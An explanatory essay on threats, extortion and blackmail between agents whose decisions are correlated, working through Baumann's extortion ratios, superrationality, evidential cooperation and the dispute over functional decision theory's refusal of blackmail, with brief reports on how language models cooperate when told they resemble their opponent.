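# Threats and extortion among agents with correlated decisions

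## What makes a threat, and what it means for decisions to be correlated

A threat is an announcement that one party, the threatener, will harm another, the target, unless the target does what the threatener wants. Threats occur in wage bargaining, kidnapping, nuclear deterrence and quarrels over which film to see, and economists and military strategists have been developing theories of them since the 1950s. Most of that work deals with the problem that carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, and once the target has refused, the harm comes too late to change the target's mind. A smaller and newer literature, mostly decision theory and forum essays, is about agents who reason alike and therefore tend to choose alike. Such an agent's decision to threaten may be evidence about what others will do, including what they will do to it.

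Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* uses a small example. Alice and Bob each have $10,000, care only about money, and value each additional dollar as much as the last. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She can threaten to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. Alice first chooses whether to make this threat. If she does, Bob either pays or refuses. If he refuses, Alice chooses whether to press the button.

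| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice lets it drop | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |

Once Bob has refused, Alice is choosing between the last two rows. Pressing would cost her $500 and gain her nothing, since Bob won't pay the $1,000 either way, so she lets it drop. Bob can work this out beforehand, so he refuses. Alice can foresee his refusal, so she has no reason to threaten him. Reasoning from the last choice back to the first in this way is called backward induction. Game theorists' standard test of a credible plan, subgame perfection, uses the same idea. A plan passes only if each player would still want to follow it from any point in the game onward.

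Yet people do pay. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that although the threatener has no incentive to carry out such a threat, it may have an incentive to bind itself to do so, because the threat, not its fulfilment, achieves the aim. If Bob believes Alice, she collects $1,000 and never spends the $500. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, observes that a threat costs its maker only if it fails, whereas a promise costs its maker if it succeeds. But it is hard to get Bob to believe the threat. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture from 1959, called this problem the "built-in implausibility" of threats.

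A threat is credible if the target has good reason to believe the threatener will carry it out after a refusal. Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, gives two ways a threat can be credible between rational players. Carrying it out may be the threatener's best response for reasons the target had not considered. Alice might enjoy ruining people, for example, or be unable to resist revenge. Or carrying it out may benefit her later, because others will take her next threat seriously. Alice could also make a commitment, a step that binds her later choice and that Bob can verify.

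The word "threat" can mean either a message or a harmful choice open to a player. *Credible Threats* (2025) draws this distinction and suggests that much of classical game theory is about the choice. Below, "threat" means the message, and "execution" means carrying out the harmful choice.

### When extortion is worth trying

Extortion is a demand backed by a threat to make the target worse off than it would otherwise have been. In a companion essay, *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann proposes three conditions for it to work well, each a ratio of payoffs:

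- What the threatener gains if the target pays, divided by what execution costs the threatener. For Alice this is 1,000/500, or 2. Baumann calls it r₁ and expects extortion to need a value above 1.
- What the target loses by paying, divided by the further loss if it refuses and the threatener executes. For Bob this is 1,000/9,000, about 0.11. This is r₂, and it should be below 1.
- The harm of execution to the target, divided by its cost to the threatener: 10,000/500, or 20. This is t, and it should be above 1.

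Changing the numbers shows what the ratios measure. If the button cost Alice $5,000, r₁ would drop to 0.2 and she would be risking a large loss for a small gain. If she asked for only $10, r₂ would be about 0.001 and Bob might pay just to stop worrying. If she asked for $9,000, r₂ would be 9 and paying would be nearly as bad for Bob as losing everything.

The case for t is weaker. Baumann supports it with a version in which the button also destroys all of Alice's own money, so that t falls to 1 and the threat stops being plausible. But r₁ falls to 0.1 in that version, which is enough to explain the result. Where the demand is a plain transfer of money, the condition on t adds nothing to the conditions on r₁ and r₂. With the original button, r₁ above 1 means a demand of more than $500, the cost of pressing it, and r₂ below 1 means a demand of less than $5,000, half of what it destroys. A demand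 can meet both conditions only if the button destroys more than twice what it costs to press, which puts t above 2.

The ratio t would make a difference of its own when the threatener values the concession more than the target minds giving it up. Schelling rejects the condition in such cases. He argues that a driver who threatens to smash an old car with a new one may succeed if the other driver believes the threat. Slantchev likewise sets out to disprove the idea that a credible threat must hurt the opponent more. Comparing the two losses also only makes sense when both are in a common currency such as dollars. Utility has no natural unit, so doubling all of Alice's numbers doesn't change her preferences, but it halves t and leaves the other two ratios unchanged.

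The ratios still help show what a counterthreat does. Suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Baumann notes that this is equivalent to Bob having no button and Alice having one that costs her $2,500 and Bob $11,000. Her r₁ falls from 2 to 0.4, and the threat no longer looks worth making.

These conditions don't give Alice a reason to press, though. Even with every ratio in her favour, pressing after Bob refuses costs her $500 and gains her nothing. The conditions measure how much she would like Bob to believe her, and how much he would lose by wrongly disbelieving her. Baumann leaves open how credibility fits into the scheme.

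### Extortion, trade and the default outcome

Once Alice has made her threat, her position with Bob looks a lot like bargaining. If Bob pays, Alice ends with $11,000 and Bob with $9,000. If he refuses and she presses the button, she ends with $9,500 and he ends with nothing. Both are better off if he pays than if she presses the button, just as a buyer and seller are both better off with a sale than without one.

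Both situations have the same game tree. The first player either leaves things as they are or makes a demand. If there is a demand, the second player gives in or resists. If the second player resists, the first follows through or backs down. A seller who says "a thousand dollars or I walk away" is the first player, and so is Alice. Each hopes the other side gives in and would rather not have to follow through.

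Trade and extortion differ in how they compare with the default outcome, the branch at the top where nobody demands anything. If the seller walks away, the buyer is back at the default, with the money and without the goods, but if Alice presses, Bob ends up $10,000 below it. Bob would have been better off if Alice had never existed or had never been able to make a believable threat, which isn't true of a buyer and an honest shopkeeper. Under Baumann's definitions, trade improves both parties' positions relative to the default, while in extortion one party threatens to push the other below it. Retaliation also hurts both sides, but only in response to something harmful the other side did.

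Whether an act counts as extortion therefore depends heavily on the default, and people disagree about what the default is. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took it to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviets assumed that a country could station missiles with its allies, as the United States had done in Turkey, so each side could sincerely accuse the other of extortion.

Baumann mentions one possible definition of an agent's default behavior, which is what it would have done if it were simply maximizing its own utility. The problem he sees is that a pure egoist would not help a stranger in an emergency, so a law that punishes people for failing to help would count as extortion. A forum discussion, *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, gives the opposite case, in which a man will pull a drowning child out of a pond only if a bystander pays him $1,000. If the default is what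 an egoist would do, he is selling a service, but it feels like blackmail because people take the default to be what he ought to do. The same discussion includes the example of a firefighters' strike in which the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering the public.

Another test, which uses expectations instead of a default, is whether the target would be better off if everyone knew in advance that it never gave in. Bob would be, since Alice would have no reason to threaten him. A shopper known never to pay for anything would be worse off, since no one would sell them food. In the drowning child case, the man is extorting if he would have jumped in even knowing he would not be paid, which is a question of fact. This test seems closer to what people object to, but applying it requires knowing what the threatener would have done if it had expected something different from the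 target, and that can be as hard to settle as the default was.

### Decisions that go together

Bob's reputation for refusing would protect him through ordinary causation, because Alice would hear about it. Correlated decisions are stranger, and are usually introduced with a prisoner's dilemma between near-copies.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a prisoner's dilemma between two players who sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. The players know that they reason in the same way, from the same considerations.

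The argument for defecting is that it pays an extra $1,000 whatever the other player does. The argument for cooperating is that the two players will almost certainly choose alike, so the outcomes worth considering are $1 million each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect.

Lewis (1979) shows in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that very little similarity between the players is enough to favor cooperation. Let p be one player's estimate of the probability that the other chooses as she does. Given that she cooperates, she should expect p × $1,000,000. Given that she defects, she should expect (1 − p) × $1,000,000 plus the sure $1,000. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff once p is above 0.5005.

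That figure depends on the stakes. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use the more familiar payoffs of 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 when the choices differ. By the same calculation, p must be above 0.75 for cooperating to have the higher expected payoff. At the 90% they mention, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. At 80%, the figure in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), the values are 1.6 and 1.4. Whether an agent should cooperate therefore depends on how strongly the decisions are correlated and how much the agent gives up by acting on the correlation.

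Lewis held that defecting is rational however similar the players are, and however sure they are of choosing alike, because neither player's choice affects what the other does. He was right about that causal fact, and everyone in this debate accepts it, but they disagree about whether it settles what a player should do.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare players whose decisions are correlated to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, though neither has influenced the other. Shared history can also produce a match between players. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) mentions players who both learned decision theory in college, or who had a briefing before the game. Leslie (1991) considers the extreme case of an exact double in the other half of the universe. He can get a bird killed there just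 by throwing a stone in the right way here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and says it is not true causation. A mere coincidence is a weaker link still, since if both calculators happen to be pink, repainting one does not change the other.

Correlation between decisions is different from reputation, though both link what Alice does to what others do. Reputation works only if someone sees Alice press the button, or hears of it, and later treats her differently. The decisions of near-copies would be correlated even if they met only once, in secret, and died the next day. In the case of threats, Alice's decision could be correlated with those of other people deciding whether to threaten, or with Bob's.

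### Four ways of choosing

An agent that follows causal decision theory judges each option by what choosing it would cause. In the prisoner's dilemma, it treats the other player's choice as unknown but fixed, so it defects, even against an exact copy of itself.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory judges each act by the outcome it should expect given that it performs the act. It cooperates with a copy of itself because its cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. The standard objection is that it also relies on such evidence when it shouldn't. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. The agent gives up smoking because smoking would indicate that it probably has the lesion, though some versions of the theory avoid this result.

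Under functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs or is predicted. It cooperates with its copy, whose choice comes from the same procedure, and it smokes, because the lesion does not involve anyone predicting its choice. The theory's weakness is that the agent has to imagine its procedure giving an output that it logically cannot give, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists.

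An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned what situation it was in. The usual example is Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in the desert when a driver who is very good at spotting lies offers a lift in return for $1,000 on arrival. Causal and evidential agents would not pay once safely in town, so the driver leaves them behind. The updateless agent would pay, because paying was part of the policy that looked best, so it gets the lift. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) notes that choosing policies this way is not enough to produce cooperation with a copy, since an agent can do so and still regard its copy's policy as independent of its own. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, as Soares and Fallenstein describe it, therefore combines the choice of policies with the logical link between copies.

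The hitchhiker in town is in much the same position as Alice after Bob's refusal, since each would lose something by following through and could no longer gain anything from it. Baumann draws this parallel and infers that a purely causal agent might be unable to commit itself to executing a threat, in which case its targets could ignore the threat. An agent that keeps to policies might be able to commit itself, so Bob would have less reason to ignore its threats.

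### Two kinds of confidence

Suppose Alice is confident that her threat falls only on Bob. She might believe that she will make threats but never receive them, which we call role confidence. Or she might believe that carrying out the threat would hurt nobody except Bob. Harm to anyone else is called spillover harm.

She can have either belief without the other. She might believe that her button affects only Bob's account, but that a third person, Carol, has a button that affects Alice's account. Or she might believe that no one can harm her, but that her button wipes out Bob's whole bank. Spillover need not involve money or physical damage. Baumann counts overlap between the target's values and those of other powerful agents as spillover, because a threat to destroy something Bob loves also threatens anyone else who loves it.

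Later sections cover role confidence and confidence about spillover separately, because they bear on different reasons for restraint. Baumann expects agents on average to favour measures that make threats harder, as long as they are unsure which side of a future threat they will be on. Role confidence removes that uncertainty. Confidence about spillover concerns who else has a grievance once Alice has pressed the button, and whether they can do anything about it.

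## The view that correlation gives an agent reason not to threaten

Baumann argues in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that an agent has a reason not to extort others if it believes that doing so makes others more likely to extort it, through correlated decision-making. Baumann thinks this reason could be a strong one. Suppose Alice is deciding whether to threaten Bob, while Carol is deciding whether to threaten Alice. Carol will never hear what Alice did to Bob. But if Alice and Carol think about such decisions in much the same way, Alice's choice to threaten is a sign that Carol will threaten too.

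The argument gives a causal decision theorist no reason to hold back, since holding back wouldn't change what Carol does. Baumann also makes an exception for agents with role confidence, who are sure they will only ever make threats.

Baumann spends only a few sentences on all this. The idea behind it comes from earlier work on cooperation.

### Hofstadter's letter

In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter, then a columnist for *Scientific American*, wrote to twenty friends and asked each to reply with a single letter, C for cooperate or D for defect, without consulting anyone. Each reply would count as that person's move in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors would get $1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator would get $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each player would collect $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

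Hofstadter (1985) argues in *Metamagical Themas* that the players should all have cooperated. If reasoning alone settles the question, every rational player will reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. All the players will send the same letter, so each should send the one that pays more when everyone sends it. He calls players superrational if they are rational, count on each other to be rational, count on each other to count on it, and so on. He denies that this involves any strange form of causation. A player who changes her mind does not alter the answers in other people's sealed envelopes, but she should change her estimate of what those answers are.

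Fourteen of the twenty defected and collected $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15. Sidney Nagel defected because his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's. Scott Buresh came closer to Hofstadter's reasoning. He assumed that the others thought as he did, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and concluded that six or seven people would cooperate. He then defected because he would make about three times as much that way. He had treated his inclinations as evidence about what the others would do, but hadn't treated his final decision the same way. Even some of the cooperators had other motives. Charles Brenner, for example, didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector.

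So clever people don't necessarily reason superrationally on their own, although Hofstadter later wished his letter had stressed that all the players were rational. The result is little evidence about whether they should reason this way, and Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, doubts that any experiment could settle that question. If someone makes money by cooperating with an exact copy of herself, a causal decision theorist will reply that the copy would have cooperated anyway, so she would have made more by defecting.

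Some artificial agents reason this way. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine large language models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine defected essentially every time. The researchers then gave each model a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similar it was to the other player. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. Of the other three, GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, GPT-4o chose more or less at random, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all above that.

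The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly out of self-interest. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, and concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. But some models also cooperated when the score supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses, which provide no evidence about how anyone will choose. These models may have been responding partly to the word "similarity".

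*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a theoretical work, describes learning agents designed from the start to treat their own deliberation as evidence about what similar agents will do. These agents cooperate with a copy because they expect a higher reward for themselves.

### Sparing people who can't return the favour

Hofstadter's players could all help one another, but Bob has no button, so he can't threaten Alice, and she gets nothing from him in return for sparing him. Oesterheld explains why she may still have reason to spare him. His paper, which proposed what is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, is about agents too far apart in the universe ever to interact, but its points about whom to help also apply on a small scale. He credits Gary Drescher, whose 2006 book *Good and Real* had already noted that cooperation through correlation does not require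 reciprocity.

In one of Oesterheld's examples, the donation circle, six people who reason alike each choose between keeping $2 and giving $5 to the next person around the circle. Nobody can repay the person who gives to her. Over many rounds, ordinary reciprocity could work in principle, but a player's generosity would come back to her only if every other player gave in turn. With correlated decisions, the size of the circle makes no difference. Each player only needs to consider how likely the person behind her is to give, given that she gives.

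In the donation ladder, the players stand in a long line, and each can give $5 to the person below or keep $2. The person at the top has nobody to receive from, and the person at the bottom has nobody to give to. No one can repay a player for giving, even indirectly, so reciprocity would fail however many times they played. But the players don't know their positions. In a long line, a player almost certainly has someone above her who faces the same choice and doesn't know her position either. If she gives, that person has probably given too, so she can expect $5, compared with only her own $2 if she keeps the money.

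The same reasoning would apply to a ladder of threats, where each person can extort the one below and doesn't know whether anyone stands above. Alice would have a reason to spare Bob, even though Bob can do nothing to her, because someone above Alice may be making the same decision about her. Oesterheld has a similar example about conquest. The leader of a powerful civilization meets a much weaker one, and advisers recommend destroying it and taking its resources. Most civilizations hide, so nobody knows which is the most powerful. Oesterheld thinks the leader has good reason to ignore the advice if the civilizations' decisions are correlated enough.

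If Alice tries to do better with the rule "nobody makes threats except Alice", she should expect Carol to exempt herself too. Oesterheld gives a parallel example from a donation game, in which a player called Dennis decides that everyone should cooperate unless their name is Dennis. The other players don't share his reasons for exempting Dennis, but each of them also wants to be an exception. His reasoning is therefore evidence that a player called Dana has decided that everyone should cooperate except Dana.

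Oesterheld makes an exception for anyone who doesn't cooperate superrationally. Superrational agents can exclude such people, because agents who all adopt this rule will still cooperate with each other. The same exception could apply to threats. If Bob is a committed causal decision theorist, Alice could adopt the rule "threaten only people who don't reason as I do", expect Carol to adopt it too, and still be safe from her. The argument would then give Alice no reason to spare Bob, except perhaps that she can't be sure how he reasons. It therefore protects far fewer people than a moral rule against extortion would.

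### How much correlation is enough

Oesterheld works out the condition for two similar agents who each choose between giving the other a benefit B (cooperating) and keeping a smaller benefit b for themselves (defecting). P(C|C) is the probability that the other agent cooperates if this one does, and P(C|D) is the probability that the other cooperates if this one defects.

An agent that cooperates should expect P(C|C) × B. An agent that defects should expect P(C|D) × B, plus the b it has kept. Cooperating is therefore better when

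B > b / (P(C|C) − P(C|D)).

If the agents are certain to choose alike, the difference between the two probabilities is 1, and B only has to be larger than b. Oesterheld also considers a case where each agent is 80% likely to do whatever the other does. The difference is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the benefit from the other has to be more than 5/3 times what the agent gives up. The donation ladder passes this test, since $5 is 2.5 times $2.

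With more players, a weaker correlation can also be enough to justify cooperating. In Oesterheld's version of Hofstadter's game, each of twenty people can either add $2 to everyone else's payoff or take $5 for themselves. With only one other player, cooperating would never be worthwhile, because it would mean giving up $5 for at most $2. With nineteen, it is worthwhile if it raises each of the others' chances of cooperating by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

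Kundu and colleagues derive a similar kind of threshold from a new definition of equilibrium. In a standard Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In their "similarity equilibrium", all players follow the same strategy, and none can gain by changing it if each of the others would make the same change with a given probability. In their prisoner's dilemma, universal cooperation is the only such equilibrium when that probability is above 1/2. They offer this mainly as a description of how language models choose, and leave open whether an ideally rational agent should choose that way.

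If an agent already knows enough about what the others will do, her own choice may no longer be evidence about them. In one of Oesterheld's stories, a player is about to mail her decision to cooperate when a postal worker who has an excellent record of predictions tells her that eighteen of the other nineteen players will defect. Her own choice now gives her almost no new evidence about them, so she has little reason to cooperate. The postal worker tells all the other players similar things, and nearly everyone defects. Likewise, if Alice already knows whether Carol will threaten her, sparing Bob is no longer evidence about Carol, though an updateless agent might spare him anyway.

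### The same calculation for threats

Oesterheld's condition can be adapted to threats. As an illustration, let g be what Alice expects to gain by threatening Bob, and l what she expects to lose if someone threatens her. Let q be the chance that anyone is in a position to threaten her. Finally, let c be the rise in the probability that such a person threatens her, given that she threatens Bob. If she makes her threat, she gains g but should expect to lose an additional q × c × l. Threatening pays only if

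g > q × c × l.

Suppose everyone has a button like Alice's and demands $1,000, targets refuse one time in ten, and threateners always press the button after a refusal. When Alice threatens someone, she has a 90% chance of gaining $1,000 and a 10% chance of losing the $500 it costs to press, so g is $900 − $50 = $850. When someone threatens her, she has a 90% chance of paying $1,000 and a 10% chance of losing all her $10,000, so l is $900 + $1,000 = $1,900.

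If c is 0.6, as in Oesterheld's 80% case, and q is 1, meaning that someone can certainly threaten her, Alice should expect an additional loss of 0.6 × $1,900 = $1,140. That is more than the $850 she would gain, so she refrains. Both assumptions favour restraint, since someone in her position might be fairly safe from threats, and 0.6 may be far too high for strangers, as later sections discuss. With q at 1, she would break even at a c of about 0.45.

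The break-even point also depends heavily on how often targets refuse:

| Share of targets who refuse | Gain from threatening (g) | Loss from being threatened (l) | Value of c above which Alice refrains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $1,000 | $1,000 | None: she breaks even at 1 |
| 1% | $985 | $1,090 | 0.90 |
| 10% | $850 | $1,900 | 0.45 |
| 20% | $700 | $2,800 | 0.25 |
| 50% | $250 | $5,500 | 0.05 |

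If nobody ever refuses, nobody presses a button, and extortion only moves $1,000 from one person to another. Alice would gain as much by threatening as she would lose by being threatened, so even perfect correlation would leave her indifferent. In this example, then, correlation gives her a reason not to threaten only if some people refuse to pay, and that reason gets weaker the more reliably people pay.

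### Measures against extortion

At a 10% refusal rate, each threat earns the threatener $850 on average and costs the target $1,900, so together they lose $1,050, which is what Baumann means by calling extortion negative-sum. Even if every target paid, extortion would probably still be wasteful, because people who expect threats prepare for them. Baumann suggests that they might build counterthreats, form alliances, or hold their wealth in forms useless to a threatener, such as knowledge.

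Extortion is negative-sum, so agents who don't know whether they will make threats or receive them have reason to favour measures against it. Someone equally likely to be in Alice's position or Bob's loses $525 on average per threat, and should be willing to pay up to that amount to prevent one.

This reason doesn't depend on correlation, so a causal decision theorist can accept it too. But it is a reason to support general measures, such as a law against extortion, and doesn't by itself give anyone a reason not to make threats. A causal decision theorist could campaign for such a law and, if the campaign failed, still threaten someone.

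Getting people to pay for such measures is harder. Suppose ten people can each give $200 to a fund for prosecuting extortionists, and each contribution reduces every person's expected losses by $50. If they all contribute, each saves $500 and comes out $300 ahead. But a contributor gets back only $50 of her own $200, so each would do better to let the others pay. Baumann describes work against extortion as a public goods game of this kind, a prisoner's dilemma with many players. He is also unsure whether such measures are worth their cost to the average agent.

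The payoffs are also unequal, because some agents are more vulnerable than others. If each contribution saved one especially vulnerable member $250, she would contribute regardless of what the others did. Baumann expects more vulnerable agents to contribute more, other things being equal.

Correlation could in principle help here too. If each of the other nine is more likely to contribute when one member does, she can count part of their contributions as a return on her own. In this example, contributing becomes worthwhile once it raises each of the others' chances of contributing by more than a third, which may be a lot to expect in practice. Kundu and colleagues calculated that the same similarity of just over 1/2 should be enough for cooperation in their public goods game, but their language models were much worse at cooperating on the basis of similarity with more than two players.

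## The view that targets who refuse make threats pointless

In the argument from correlation, Alice spares Bob because her choice is evidence about Carol's. But Bob may also be able to protect himself by being firmly disposed to refuse. If Alice can predict that he would refuse, she has nothing to gain by threatening him, so he may never face a threat. Here the relevant correlation is between Bob's decision and Alice's prediction of it.

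### The blackmail letter

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a dilemma adapted from Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her target $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target pays $1,000 within 24 hours. Once she starts the program, the target gets a letter, and she cannot stop publication herself. She predicts the target perfectly, and she starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay.

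| What the target would do | What the blackmailer predicts | Target loses | Blackmailer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | Payment | $1,000 | Gains $1,000 |
| Refuse | Refusal | Nothing | Gains nothing |
| Refuse | Payment, wrongly | $1,000,000 | Loses $1,000,000 |

The program makes the threat credible because this blackmailer, unlike Alice, can't drop her threat after a refusal. She also takes a large risk for a small gain, so starting the program is worthwhile only if she is more than 99.9% sure of payment.

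When the letter arrives, a causal agent reasons that the program is already running, so it can lose either $1,000 or $1,000,000, and it pays. An evidential agent pays too. Before the letter came, a tendency to refuse would have been good evidence that no letter was coming, but now refusing is only evidence that the agent will lose $1,000,000. The blackmailer can predict that both agents will pay, so she threatens both. Either agent would have paid beforehand for a way to bind itself to refuse.

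A functional agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure gave one answer or the other. If the answer is "pay", the blackmailer foresees it and starts the program, and the agent loses $1,000. If the answer is "refuse", she foresees that too and leaves the agent alone, so no letter comes. Refusing looks better, so the agent refuses.

Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the agents who would refuse. An agent that would pay loses $1,000 every time. An agent that would refuse loses $1,000,000 in 0.09% of cases, an average loss of $900. The functional agent therefore refuses, even after it has received the letter and knows that the blackmailer predicted wrongly, because it is choosing an answer for every case in which she predicts its procedure, including the great majority in which no letter arrives.

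The agent isn't committed to refusing at any price. Once the error rate is above 0.1%, refusing costs more than $1,000 on average, and the agent pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as an example of a rate at which it would pay, which must be a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110 on average. They may have meant 0.11%.)

Causal agents do better with another letter that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor writes to her in only two cases: she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or she has termites and won't pay. An evidential agent pays, because paying would be strong evidence that the house is sound. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. Homeowners who would pay have termites just as often as those who would refuse, and they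 lose an extra $1,000 whenever the house is sound. Causal and functional agents both refuse. The letter isn't a threat, since its sender harms nobody, but the evidential agent goes wrong for the same reason as in the smoking example.

### The objection that the agent knowingly takes the worse outcome

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz explains why Yudkowsky and Soares's paper did not convince him. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is an extremely good but imperfect predictor. The target is certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing has no value as a signal to anyone. Schwarz thinks the target should obviously pay, because this person has already received the demand and can no longer avoid receiving it, even if people who refuse rarely get such demands.

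MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, turns the same complaint into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what each option will bring, it should take the option with the best result. His example has two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right box. If she had predicted the left box, she would have put no bomb in it, and she is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe, so its choice can't affect anyone else. Functional decision theory recommends taking the box with the bomb.

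Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, replied to MacAskill that this is like objecting to a good bet because it lost. Judged before any prediction is made, a policy of going left saves $100 almost every time and carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of death. It is the better policy unless dying is at least as bad as losing about $10²⁶. Demski argues that a decision problem should include how agents come to face it, and that we should compare policies across all the ways things could have gone.

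*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) makes the example less strange by turning it into a ransomware attack. A criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. He loses something if he attacks a company that refuses, so he attacks only companies he expects to pay. He will almost never attack a company that always refuses, but if he misjudges one and attacks, the company loses its data. On this account, that loss is the downside of a policy that did well everywhere else.

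Unlike a gambler, who can't take back a lost bet, a target who has received a blackmail letter can still pay, and this difference matters to the critics. Both sides agree that it would have been good to be bound to refuse, but they disagree about whether an agent that isn't bound should refuse anyway. MacAskill would assess character and acts separately, so refusing blackmail may be part of the best character to have even though paying is still the right act once the demand has come. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), also distinguishes between dispositions that benefit an agent and acts that are rational.

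Whether payers or refusers end up richer depends on which agents one counts, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the blackmailer, with her 0.09% error rate, considers a million agents who would pay and a million who would refuse. The payers lose $1 billion in total. Only 900 of the refusers get a letter, and they lose $900 million in total, so the refusers do better as a group. But among agents who get a letter, each payer loses $1,000 and each refuser loses $1,000,000. Schwarz accepts both comparisons and thinks the second is closer to the right test of a decision theory.

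One proposed solution is to stop calling the refusal rational. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) suggests that people commit themselves now, in general terms, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who later gets a blackmail letter refuses out of loyalty to that earlier decision, much as someone might get up early because they resolved to the night before. This approach recommends the same acts as functional decision theory. Whether people could keep such a commitment when their lives were at stake is a psychological question.

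Committing in advance doesn't help an agent that never had the chance to do so. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026), by the same author, considers an AI whose creator blackmails it immediately. The author argues that justifying refusal in that case requires an unusual claim about reality. Perhaps the agent's choice prevents blackmail in other branches of reality, or makes its own present situation impossible. Or perhaps the agent should think of itself as an abstract computation that might not be running in the situation it seems to see. The author is sympathetic to such claims but complains that defenders of the theory rarely state them. This seems right about where the disagreement lies, because the two sides differ mostly over the word "rational" when an agent could have prepared.

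Schwarz also points out that a causal agent can be just as hard to blackmail if it is proud enough. Someone who would rather ruin the blackmailer than submit to her has an ordinary reason to refuse. In the case of the $1,000,000 program, this person would have to value the refusal itself at more than $999,000, the difference between the two losses. Such pride is also less flexible than a policy, because the proud agent would refuse even if the blackmailer's predictions were poor. But a blackmailer who expects a target to refuse has the same reason to stay away in either case, whether or not the refusal is rational.

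### Paying some of the time

A target that always refuses suffers the full harm whenever a threatener wrongly expects it to give in. Some writers on decision theory propose a compromise in which the target sometimes gives in, but with a probability low enough that the threatener would have done better not to make the threat.

The idea is easiest to see in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division of $10 and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Suppose the second player thinks $5 each is fair, and the first offers her $4. If she always accepts such offers, he gets $6. If she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, she still gets $4 most of the time, but he can expect slightly less than $5, so he would have done better to offer an even split.

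Bob can do the same with Alice. Suppose she always presses her button when he refuses. She gains $1,000 when he pays and loses $500 when he doesn't, so she breaks even if he pays one time in three.

| Chance that Bob pays | Alice's expected gain from threatening | Bob's expected loss if she threatens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | −$500 | $10,000 |
| 30% | −$50 | $7,300 |
| 33.3% | $0 | $7,000 |
| 50% | $250 | $5,500 |
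| 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If the target has a 30% chance of paying, Alice still loses on average by threatening him. If she threatens him anyway, he expects to lose $7,300 instead of the $10,000 he would lose by always refusing. In general, threatening is unprofitable when the chance of payment is below 1/(1 + r₁), where r₁ is Baumann's ratio of the threatener's gain from payment to her cost of carrying out the threat. For Alice, r₁ is 2, so the chance must be below one third.

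The compromise is much more attractive where carrying out a threat costs the threatener a lot. In the blackmail dilemma r₁ is only 0.001, so the target can pay up to 99.9% of the time without making threats profitable. If it pays 99.8% of the time, the blackmailer should expect to lose about $1,000 by starting the program. If she starts it by mistake, the target's expected loss is about $3,000, compared with $1,000,000 under a policy of always refusing. This works only if the blackmailer can't predict the outcome of the target's random choice. If she can, she will send the letter only when the target is going to pay.

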